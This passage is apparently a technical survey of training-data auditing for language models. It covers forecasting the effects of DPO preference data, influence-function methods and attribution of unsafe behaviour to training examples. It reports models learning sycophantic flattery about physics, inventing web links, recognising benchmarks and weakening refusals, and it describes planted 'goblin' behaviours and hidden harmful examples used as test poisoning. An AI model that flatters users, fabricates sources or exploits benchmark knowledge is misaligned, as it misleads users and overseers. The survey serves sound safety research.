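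A direct comparison on datasets with known effects would help settle how much the activations add. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* provides thousands of datasets with measured effects and proposes them as a test for methods of this kind. An activation method would have to do better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, which only read the examples.

### What the method found in Dolci

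The response view suggested that Dolci's preference pairs would weaken the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and tests on standard safety benchmarks confirmed this. Refusals weakened in Olmo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. In one of Goodfire's examples, a user asks for details of an illegal weapon modification, supposedly for a thriller. The model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards. DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so the data seem to have made them more compliant in general.

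The prompt view found more specific effects. In addition to the fan fiction about dying fish, these included:

- **Invented links.** When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model provided many more web links after DPO. Nearly all the ones that the researchers checked were made up.
- **Flattery about physics.** The model praised users who sent it profound-sounding but meaningless ideas about physics. Before DPO, it had answered them neutrally.
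- **Knowledge of benchmarks.** The model got better at recognising which test dataset a question came from, which makes its scores on such tests less trustworthy.

The physics result is especially useful for judging the method because ordinary tests would have missed it. Goodfire had expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic overall, but the model's score on general sycophancy benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers used the clusters to decide where to look, then wrote physics prompts that confirmed the effect.

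We can't tell from these successes how often a highly ranked combination is a false alarm. Bhalla and colleagues describe these findings as some of the most interesting, so the findings are not a random sample of the method's predictions. To find out, someone would have to count how many of the predictions come true, as with SALVE's warnings.

### The planted goblins

Goodfire also describes a test on a behaviour its researchers introduced deliberately. They added goblins to part of the training data, and the resulting model mentioned them in about half of its answers. The company says its method could identify this behaviour and remove it.

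The goblin experiment supports only the claim about removal. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 5% of Dolci's SFT responses to include goblins and replaced about 5% of its preference pairs with new ones in which the chosen response mentioned goblins. They represented the habit with a direction made from pairs of goblin-filled and neutral responses, as they did for formality or overconfidence, so they had chosen the target in advance. A test of discovery would give the altered dataset to someone who didn't know about the goblins and check whether a goblin cluster ranked near the top. Goblins might be easy to find, since they would have appeared in thousands of chosen responses and few rejected ones.

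Removal worked well. The most direct technique was reward shaping, which changes the DPO loss for a pair to

−log σ(βΔ_θ + λs)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Δ_θ measures how much training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the constant β scales this change. The new term s measures how much more of the unwanted trait the chosen response shows than the rejected one, and λ sets the weight of this term. When the chosen response mentions goblins much more than the rejected one, λs is large and the loss is already low, so training changes the model's weights less. Steering the activations towards goblins during training, or asking for goblins in the prompt as in inoculation prompting, works for a similar reason.

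### Behaviours that were harder to remove

The researchers could not always prevent the behaviours they found in real data. Reward shaping fairly consistently made models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The researchers had less success with invented links, flattery about physics, fish stories and knowledge of benchmarks. The best technique reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and these links were still more common than before DPO.

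The fish stories show one reason for this. Bhalla and colleagues deleted the preference pairs that matched relevant text patterns, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, where the model had probably learned the habit. Other preference pairs, perhaps ones that rewarded fan fiction in general, then strengthened it. An audit of one training stage can therefore miss the main cause of a behavior even if it finds a real one.

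Concepts also overlap. In another experiment, the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables. Most techniques also reduced other habits. Techniques based on SAE features were more precise but often removed less of the intended habit, perhaps because the SAE had split it into several features. A cluster labelled "bold text" may therefore represent only part of what the model will learn, or a broader style.

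### Describing preferences without the trained model

An auditor may not need the activations of the model that will be trained. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) get readable descriptions of preference data using a separate embedding model, which turns each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each pair of responses, they subtract one embedding from the other, then train an SAE on these differences. The SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. GPT-5 describes each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature is strong, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature's activity on other pairs.

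Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(c + βz + γl)

where z is the feature's value for the pair, l is the difference in length and c is a constant. Including l prevents the method from confusing a liking for some feature with a liking for longer answers.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. In LMArena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, annotators tended to prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests. Training on both datasets would give a model contradictory lessons about refusing.

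The features captured much of what could be predicted about people's choices. A model that used only these features had an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is chance), while a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for the task had 0.766. An LLM judge found that 60% of annotators' written explanations for their choices matched one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for inactive features.

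Movva and colleagues also tested one finding by retraining. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model, which scores responses and can guide a chatbot's training. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the pairs found using the feature were influential. But they didn't train a chatbot with the reward model, so they don't show how much a chatbot's behaviour would have changed.

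Their method's description of what the data reward is the same for every model, so it can't distinguish a preference that a model already has from one that would be new to it. Bhalla and colleagues' SAE at least uses concepts from the model to be trained, but their main score depends only on the difference between chosen and rejected responses, so it too could give a high rank to a habit the model already has. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same data, so it is unclear whether an embedding model that needs little compute could have made equally good forecasts for Dolci.

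Averages from either method can also mislead without their context. In another of Movva and colleagues' datasets, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Hostility to the environment probably wasn't the cause, since most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these preferences could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

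### Average shifts and rare behaviours

The gap between Bhalla and colleagues' two R² values reflects the general difficulty of forecasting the effects of rare patterns. A feature's average shift combines evidence from the whole dataset. If chosen responses use more bold text in tens of thousands of pairs, the signal is strong, training reinforces it repeatedly, and almost any sample of answers will show the result. The prompt view covers much rarer patterns, in clusters that often make up about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs in Dolci. The forecast then rests on fewer examples, training has less effect, and there are fewer test answers for measuring the change.

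Good forecasts of averages can also hide a failure to predict rare behaviours. Suppose DPO raised the rate of flattery from 10% to 90% on questions about speculative physics, and these questions made up 0.1% of prompts. Across all prompts, flattery would rise by only 0.08 percentage points. A method could miss this change completely and still have an R² of 0.9 across features, but a user who likes to discuss speculative physics would find the model very different.

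When an unsafe behaviour appears only in certain contexts, the auditor therefore needs to predict it for each context rather than on average, and then test each context with prompts written for it, as with the physics questions. Once the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, ranking individual examples with a probe can also narrow the search.

### Behaviour outside the dataset's subjects

Emergent misalignment is a different problem because it appears on subjects that the dataset doesn't cover. The most precise forecasts of it so far require some training first. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on the training subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs.

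Across models and training settings, the two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a is −1 and b is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe cooking advice about 16% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the cooking rate would rise to about 31%.

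For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. Fitting the line on four models and predicting the fifth is a harder test, and the median R² was then 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, which Mukherjee and colleagues studied in the same way. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the choice between LoRA and full training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it in the first place.

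The line changed when the researchers trained only some of the layers. For unsafe advice, b was usually lower when they trained the last three layers than when they trained the first three. For medicine and home repairs, for example, b was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three, so the same increase in unsafe medical advice came with a smaller increase in unsafe home repair advice when they trained the last three. A forecast based only on the data and the starting model would be the same in both cases.

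Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to reproduce this pattern by adding an "unsafe" vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct instead of training the model. The vector had the most effect in the middle layers and little in the early ones, where training had spread unsafe advice most readily. So adding a vector to activations, as Wang and colleagues do to simulate fine-tuning, can poorly predict how far a behaviour will spread.

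## How do influence functions assign responsibility to single examples?

Suppose a model starts flattering its users after fine-tuning, and its developers want to know which examples caused this. They could delete one example, retrain, and measure the flattery again, but doing this for every example in a dataset of 100,000 would take 100,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the results of all these runs from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how strongly one observation affects an estimate. As Zhu and Cangelosi recount in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), it spread to deep learning after Koh and Liang published practical algorithms for it in 2017.

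### From one example's importance to a score

Give each training example i an importance wᵢ that multiplies its loss ℓᵢ. In ordinary training every importance is 1, and an importance of 0 removes the example. With n examples, training looks for the model weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Call the minimum θ*. The gradient there is zero, because otherwise a small step could reduce the loss further:

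(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*) = 0

If we change the importance of example j slightly, the minimum moves, but the gradient at the new minimum is still zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to wⱼ, with every importance at 1, therefore gives

(1/n) ∇ℓⱼ(θ*) + H (dθ*/dwⱼ) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for dθ*/dwⱼ tells us how the trained weights respond to example j. To find out how a behaviour responds, we also need a number f(θ) that measures the behaviour and depends smoothly on the weights. By the chain rule, the influence of example j on f is

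Iⱼ = df/dwⱼ = −(1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ(θ*)

Here ∇f(θ*) is the direction in which changing the weights increases the behaviour fastest, and −∇ℓⱼ(θ*) is the direction in which training on example j moves them. The score is large when the two directions align. H⁻¹ adjusts for how changing the weights affects the loss on the rest of the data. Suppose an example's gradient is equally large for two weights, but the curvature of the loss is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The first weight will move only a hundredth as far, because moving it further would quickly raise the loss on other examples.

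A positive score means that increasing the example's weight wⱼ would increase f. Removing the example changes wⱼ by −1, so the predicted change in f is −Iⱼ. Zhu and Cangelosi use the same sign but take f to be the loss on a test example, so for them a positive score marks a harmful example. Other papers leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning again, so it helps to check the convention before deleting any examples.

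### A worked example with four numbers

A simple example is a model with one weight θ, trained to be close to every data point z with the loss ½(θ − z)². The total loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the points, which is 4 for the points 1, 2, 3 and 10.

Each point has the gradient θ − z, so at θ = 4 the four gradients are 3, 2, 1 and −6. The second derivative is 1 for every point, so H = 1. If f is θ, the influence of the point 10 is −(1/4)(−6) = 1.5, and the influence of the point 3 is −(1/4)(1) = −0.25. We add the two scores to predict the effect of removing both points.

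| Points removed | Predicted mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 and 10 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The influence function gives the right direction each time but underestimates the change, because it uses the curvature from all four points even when some have been removed. In this example, the true change is always n/(n − k) times the predicted one, where n is the original number of points and k is the number removed. That ratio is 4/3 when one point is removed and 2 when two are removed.

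The last row also shows that one example's effect depends on which others are present. While 10 is in the data, the point 3 is below the mean and pulls it down, so the method predicts that removing 3 as well as 10 will raise the mean from 2.5 to 2.75. But once 10 is removed, the mean is 2 and the point 3 pulls it up. Removing 3 then lowers the mean to 1.5, so its score has the wrong sign.

Removing 1% of a large dataset makes the factor n/(n − k) about 1.01, so the error is negligible, but removing half makes the factor 2. In a neural network, the curvature also changes as the weights move, which adds errors that no simple factor can correct.

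### Turning a behaviour into f

We can't differentiate the measured rate of a behaviour directly, because the model samples discrete words and the LLM judge is a separate model. The usual substitute is the average log-likelihood of K sample answers that show the behaviour:

f(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ log Pr(yₖ | xₖ)

where xₖ is a prompt and yₖ an answer to it. For flattery, the developers could use ten flattering answers that their model actually gave. The scores then estimate how much each training example contributed to the probability of those ten answers.

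A training example can make a flattering answer more likely without making the model more flattering, by teaching it the answer's length, layout or subject. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MathaMAGICal* with small models learning arithmetic. Some of the training examples with the strongest effects were worked problems in the same format as the test, so their scores reflected the format as well as the arithmetic. It helps to define f as the difference in log-likelihood between an answer that shows the behaviour and a neutral one, as in the search for datasets with surprising side effects. If the two answers are similar in length and style, much of what they share cancels out.

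The probability of particular answers can also change without affecting the behaviour. An answer that becomes a hundred times more likely raises f by 4.6, even if it's still so unlikely that no user will ever see it. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note a similar problem with ordinary fine-tuning in *LESS*, where lowering the loss on sample answers doesn't always improve performance on the task. Instead of using answers, f could measure how far the model's activations point in a trait's direction, since this also depends smoothly on the weights.

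### Testing the scores by retraining

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed what has become the standard test of attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Choose m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, all the same size.
2. Predict the effect of removing each subset by adding up its scores: P(S) = −Σ Iᵢ over the examples i in S.
3. Retrain the model without each subset and measure the true change in f, T(S).
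4. Calculate LDS = ρ( [P(S₁), …, P(Sₘ)], [T(S₁), …, T(Sₘ)] ), where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation.

The LDS is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance. Researchers usually average it over many test examples. Park and colleagues suggest retraining 100 to 500 models, which is why most LDS results come from small models.

A high LDS is good evidence that the scores contain information about the effects of removing data. But the LDS measures only how well the scores rank those effects. If we remove any two of the four points in the example above, the predicted change is exactly half the true one, but the LDS is still 1.

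Random subsets also differ from the ones an auditor would remove. Suppose 500 of 50,000 examples teach flattery. A random 1% of the data contains about five of them, so the test measures whether the scores predict the effect of slightly more or less flattery. The developers want to remove all 500, and the error from adding up their scores is likely to be much larger. Since f is usually the loss on some text, a high LDS also doesn't show that removing high-scoring examples would change how often a judge detects the behaviour.

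### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with p weights, H has p² entries. With 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so H is far too large to store or invert. It may also have no inverse, because fine-tuning usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the curvature that is never negative in any direction. The damping term λI adds a small positive curvature in every direction, which guarantees an inverse. They then need an efficient way to multiply by this inverse and to handle the gradients, since each example's gradient has one entry per trained weight.

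**TracIn** leaves out curvature altogether. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. A step on example z with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), so to a first approximation it lowers the loss on a test example z′ by η∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′). TracIn adds this up over checkpoints θ₁, θ₂, … saved during training:

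TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)·∇ℓ(z′, θₜ)

In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the approximation for single steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the true changes in loss.

TracIn measures how much each example contributed during training, whereas an influence function estimates how the model would differ without it. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, removing one may change nothing, but TracIn credits both. Crediting both can be useful in an audit, where many near-identical examples may have taught the model the same habit.

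**LESS** adapts this idea to the fine-tuning of language models. Xia and colleagues replace the training example's gradient with the step that Adam, the usual optimiser, would take. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes this step as a preconditioned gradient, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient using the average size of its past gradients. The rescaling roughly accounts for each weight's scale but ignores how weights interact. LESS also uses cosine similarity instead of a dot product, because short responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the ranking.

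To save space, LESS uses only the gradients of the LoRA matrices and multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to 8,192 numbers. This random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. For about 270,000 examples and Llama-2-7B, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. Searching the stored gradients for a new task then took less than a minute.

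Xia and colleagues used LESS to choose training data rather than to explain a model's behaviour. After training on the 5% of examples that LESS ranked highest for each of three benchmarks, Llama-2-7B scored 49.3 on average, compared with 46.0 for a random 5% and 49.6 for the full dataset. LESS also found similarities that word matching would miss. For a sample Bengali question about a passage, it chose an English example of the same kind of task, while a word-frequency search chose Bengali text for an unrelated task.

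**TRAK** keeps more of the curvature, but only after projection. Park and colleagues treat the trained model as approximately linear in its weights, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are the examples' gradients. Write φ for the projected gradient of the test example, φᵢ for that of training example i, and Φ for the matrix of all the φᵢ. The basic score is

φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

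The small matrix ΦᵀΦ stands in for the Hessian. In the last factor, pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so examples the model has already learned well count for little. Park and colleagues average the score over several models trained on random fractions of the data, such as halves, then set small scores to zero. They left out the original formula's denominator, which corrects for removing a point as the factor 4/3 did for the mean, because it made little difference.

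On image classifiers and BERT, TRAK predicted the effects of removing data about as well as a method that retrains thousands of models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But its projection can lose important information. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK found the right top-ranked example in 68% of cases with 1,350 projected dimensions, but in only 26% with 450.

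**TrackStar**, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), first divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its typical size, taken from the optimiser, so that a few weights with unusually large gradients don't dominate. It then projects the gradients, applies a small curvature matrix like TRAK's and scales each result to length 1.

**EK-FAC** stays closest to the original formula. It ignores curvature between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight matrix is a product of two vectors, the layer's input activations and the gradient at its output. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC improves on, therefore approximates the layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one for each vector. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while each of the smaller ones has about 17 million.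 EK-FAC keeps the directions that these two matrices define but remeasures the curvature along each one.

EK-FAC made it possible to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters. They searched pretraining text rather than a fine-tuning dataset, but researchers still measure methods that need less compute against EK-FAC.

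### Storing the gradients in less space

To investigate several behaviours, an auditor has to compare each one with every training gradient. Recomputing the gradients each time is slow, and storing them takes 16 gigabytes per example for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) describes a method called EOGP for compressing them. EOGP uses EK-FAC to discard less important directions, then finds the combinations of the remaining directions that vary most across the training data. It stores only whether each combination is positive or negative, along with an average size for each layer component.

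For a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces each example's gradient from 62 gigabytes to 116 kilobytes. The gradients of 100,000 examples would then take up about 12 gigabytes instead of 6 million. The matrices that do the compression take up another 481 gigabytes, regardless of the number of examples. At the reported speed of a quarter of a second per example, processing the dataset would take about seven hours on one B200 graphics processor.

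Heo and colleagues used retraining to test EOGP only on GPT-2, where it had a higher LDS with 96 kilobytes per example than other compression methods had with 1,536. For models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, they instead measured how closely EOGP's rankings matched those of EK-FAC. This is a reasonable substitute for retraining, because on GPT-2 the methods that agreed most with EK-FAC also tended to have the highest LDS. But if EK-FAC is wrong about a large model, a compression method that matches it closely will reproduce its mistakes.

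| Method | Curvature it keeps | Stored per training example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | None | Optionally, one gradient per checkpoint | One gradient per example and checkpoint |
| LESS | A scale for each weight | 8,192 numbers per checkpoint | A short training run, then one gradient per example and checkpoint |
| TRAK | Curvature between projected directions | One projected gradient per model | Several trained models, with one gradient per example for each |
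| TrackStar | A scale for each weight, then as in TRAK | One projected gradient | One gradient per example |
| EK-FAC | An approximation within each layer | Nothing, or the full gradient | Estimating the curvature, then a pass over the data for new queries |
| EOGP | As in EK-FAC, in fewer directions | 29 to 116 kilobytes for 1 to 32 billion parameters | As for EK-FAC, but with only one pass over the data |

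### Differentiating through the whole training run

Influence can also be calculated exactly. Training is a series of small updates, and each one depends smoothly on the current weights and on the importance of the examples in that step. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) apply the chain rule backwards from f, through the last update to the first, and add up each example's contributions. This gives a metagradient, a gradient taken through training, which accounts for the optimiser, the learning rate and the order of the data. The calculation needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Thrush and colleagues used the same kind of derivative as the reward for each synthetic example.

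Going backwards through training requires the model's state at every step, and storing them all would take an enormous amount of memory. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save only some of the states and rerun parts of training to recover the others. With T steps and a chosen constant k, their algorithm stores roughly k logₖ T states and needs as much compute as 1 + logₖ T training runs. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 30 stored states and four runs. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

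The results can be very accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on instruction data and predicted what its loss on exam questions would be if a random 1% of the data were removed. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. But adding up scores still introduces error, even with exact differentiation. For the four numbers above, MAGIC would still predict means of 2.5 and 2.75, because it finds the exact slope but assumes that f follows a straight line. For the same reason, its LDS falls as more data is removed.

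Differentiating back through training can also fail numerically. Lee and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch for 30,518 steps. As they worked backwards, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the gradient's size made the scores finite, but their LDS was only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps with a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. Fine-tuning is usually shorter than pretraining, and it starts from a trained model, which Ilyas and Engstrom found makes differentiation better behaved.

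An accurate score may apply only to one training run. MAGIC fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so its scores estimate how that run's model would have differed without an example. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, their rankings of the same pieces of training data correlated at only −0.01 to 0.09, but the kinds of data with the strongest effects stayed the same. Developers who plan to retrain with a new seed should therefore average the scores over several runs, or draw conclusions about types of examples rather than single ones.

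Even the average score for a type of example can mislead. Worked arithmetic problems averaged close to zero because strongly helpful and strongly harmful ones cancelled out. Yet when Lee and colleagues removed all of them and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. The scores described small changes over a short stretch of training and didn't predict the effect of removing a whole group.

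### Many queries at once

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each f, so explaining 500 answers one by one would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their computation for new queries. If an auditor wants only one set of scores for a behaviour, they can average the 500 log-likelihoods into a single f, and MAGIC then needs only one backward pass. The compute becomes a problem when the auditor wants to know whether different answers have different causes.

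Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of backward passes by running them on well-chosen mixtures of queries and estimating the individual scores from the results. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on 2,048 pieces of children's stories and attributed 500 predictions to those pieces. Accuracy, measured by LDS, was 0.995 with 500 backward passes, but fell to 0.55 with 100 and 0.39 with 50. Using the 50 passes on 50 individual predictions instead gave an LDS of 0.27.

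*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a different approach, which does computation in advance so that it can later estimate the effect of removing any subset of the training data. This preparation takes roughly log(1/δ)/ε² times as much computation as training, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1% would require about 460 times as much computation as training. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about the stability of training that Gunn has tested only on a tiny language model.

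### Which methods work before fine-tuning?

The influence formula describes the model at the end of training, so EK-FAC and EOGP need the fine-tuned weights. TRAK needs at least one trained model, and MAGIC needs a full training run that it can repeat exactly. An auditor therefore can't use any of them to forecast the effects of a training run without doing the run first.

Gradient similarity is more flexible because an auditor can calculate ∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′) for every example in the dataset with only the starting model. This estimates how a first training step on each example would affect f. Pruthi and colleagues point out that TracIn makes sense even for examples the model has never trained on. But the starting model doesn't show the behaviour yet, so the auditor would have to write the sample answers with a trait already in mind.

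The evidence for such forecasts is discouraging. When Xia and colleagues selected data using gradients from the original Llama-2-7B, the average benchmark score was 46.2, almost the same as with randomly selected data. They suspect that gradients change a lot at the start of fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found that gradient similarity at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero even over short stretches of training, on which MAGIC did well.

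LESS first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the data, which raised the benchmark score from 46.2 to 49.3. A smaller model can also do the ranking. Data that Llama-2-7B selected improved the 13-billion-parameter version about as much as data that the larger model selected. An audit done this way would take much less compute than full fine-tuning, but these experiments measured useful skills that many examples could teach. A brief warm-up may not be enough for a behaviour that appears late in training or comes from a few hundred unusual examples.

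## Can attribution find the examples behind a known unsafe behaviour?

When developers know which unsafe behaviour they are looking for, attribution can often find training examples that contribute to it, and several groups have confirmed this by retraining. In most of these experiments, researchers first hide harmful examples among harmless ones, so they can check both whether a method finds the harmful examples and whether the model becomes safer without them.

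Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed 97 harmful examples into 41,573 ordinary conversations. In each harmful example, a user of a real chatbot made a harmful request and the response complied. They also added 127 examples with unsafe requests but safe responses, so that a method that only looked for unsafe requests would raise false alarms. The harmful examples made up only 0.23% of the data, but models trained on the mixture, including Llama-3-8B, complied with many more harmful requests than models trained only on the ordinary conversations. A second version of the experiment used 65 harmful examples from another source.

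Pan and colleagues looked for the training examples behind a known unsafe behaviour by ranking the data with gradient similarity, much as LESS does. They removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. The resulting models were safer than those retrained after removing examples chosen by moderation classifiers, which are trained to recognise unsafe text. However, the test sets contained only 30 and 20 harmful requests, so a single answer changes the measured rate by 3 to 5 percentage points.

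*DATE-LM* reports a similar result in one of its set-ups. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made the retrained model safer than removing 30 chosen by Wildguard, a moderation classifier, possibly because a classifier scores only how unsafe a text looks, whereas attribution also accounts for how strongly the text affects training. But attribution doesn't always work better than having a model read the examples. When Rosser and Lee mixed harmful advice into harmless data, an LLM judge performed best of the methods they tried, followed by a probe.

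### Most of a harmful answer is harmless

The obvious way to search for responsible examples is to take a harmful answer from the trained model and look for training examples with similar gradients. Pan and colleagues found that this works poorly for long answers. An answer that explains how to break into a house also contains a polite opening, numbered steps and a lot of ordinary grammar. The gradient of its log-likelihood is a sum over all its tokens:

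∇ log Pr(y | x) = Σₜ ∇ log Pr(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the tokens that make the answer harmful contribute a vector of length 10, and the ordinary tokens contribute a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. A training example that teaches only the harmful part has a cosine similarity of 10/√(10² + 30²), or about 0.32, with the whole answer. A harmless example in the same style has a similarity of about 0.95, so it ranks much higher.

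Pan and colleagues' first solution was to change the search target to confirmed harmful training examples. They used a moderation classifier to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious examples, checked these by hand, and searched for others with gradients like those of the confirmed ones. This requires a classifier that can recognise at least some of the harmful data, so it wouldn't help with a dataset of number sequences. For gender bias, the model's answers were short enough to use as the target.

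A later version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026), separates the critical tokens, which make a text unsafe, from neutral ones such as stop words and harmless facts. Its method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces the contribution of the neutral tokens in both the target and the training examples, then compares them using either gradients or activations. In the example above, removing the ordinary part completely would raise the harmful example's similarity from 0.32 to 1. The paper reports that denoising considerably improved the detection of both harmful compliance and gender bias, and that the method outperformed the best existing ones, most of which used moderation classifiers.

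Attribution can also trace part of an answer to part of a training example. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes RepT, a method that compares texts by combining the model's activations on them with the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. The combination identified harmful examples better than either part alone in all three models tested. In one case, RepT traced the token "Na" in a model's false answer to the same token in the misinformation the model had been trained on. With this detail, an auditor could correct an error instead of deleting the whole example.

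### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also score single tokens in *IF-GUIDE*, but they first tested scoring whole documents. They trained Pythia-160M from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, so this was pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Using EK-FAC, they ranked the training documents by their influence on a varied set of toxic sentences, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but also raised the model's perplexity by 21%.

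The highest-ranked documents often contained many common words and punctuation marks that had nothing to do with toxicity. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient for non-toxic sentences from the average for toxic ones. They also computed a separate score for each token j of document i:

Sᵢⱼ = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢⱼ

Here the two g's are average gradients of log-likelihood, ℓᵢⱼ is the loss on that token alone, and H is the curvature matrix. A high score means training on the token makes toxic sentences more likely relative to harmless ones.

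Selecting just the tokens with the highest scores still didn't work well. The researchers instead started with the documents that had the most tokens in the top 1% of scores, selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, and stopped when they had 2% of the dataset. They then trained a new model with the usual loss on the other 98%, but reversed the sign of the loss for the selected tokens, so that training made those tokens less likely.

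The table shows the results for Pythia-1B. The model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and the middle column gives the percentage of prompts for which a classifier judged at least one continuation toxic.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1 | 18.7 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 44.8 | 18.5 |
| Remove documents a classifier calls toxic | 35.7 | 18.6 |
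| DPO after training | 43.3 | 19.1 |
| Steer each word choice with a reward model | 13.8 | – |
| IF-Guide | 6.5 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. This side effect nearly disappeared when Coalson and colleagues applied the method to pretrained models, including Pythia-2.8B. After further training on up to 800 million tokens, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 4 to 8 times lower, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

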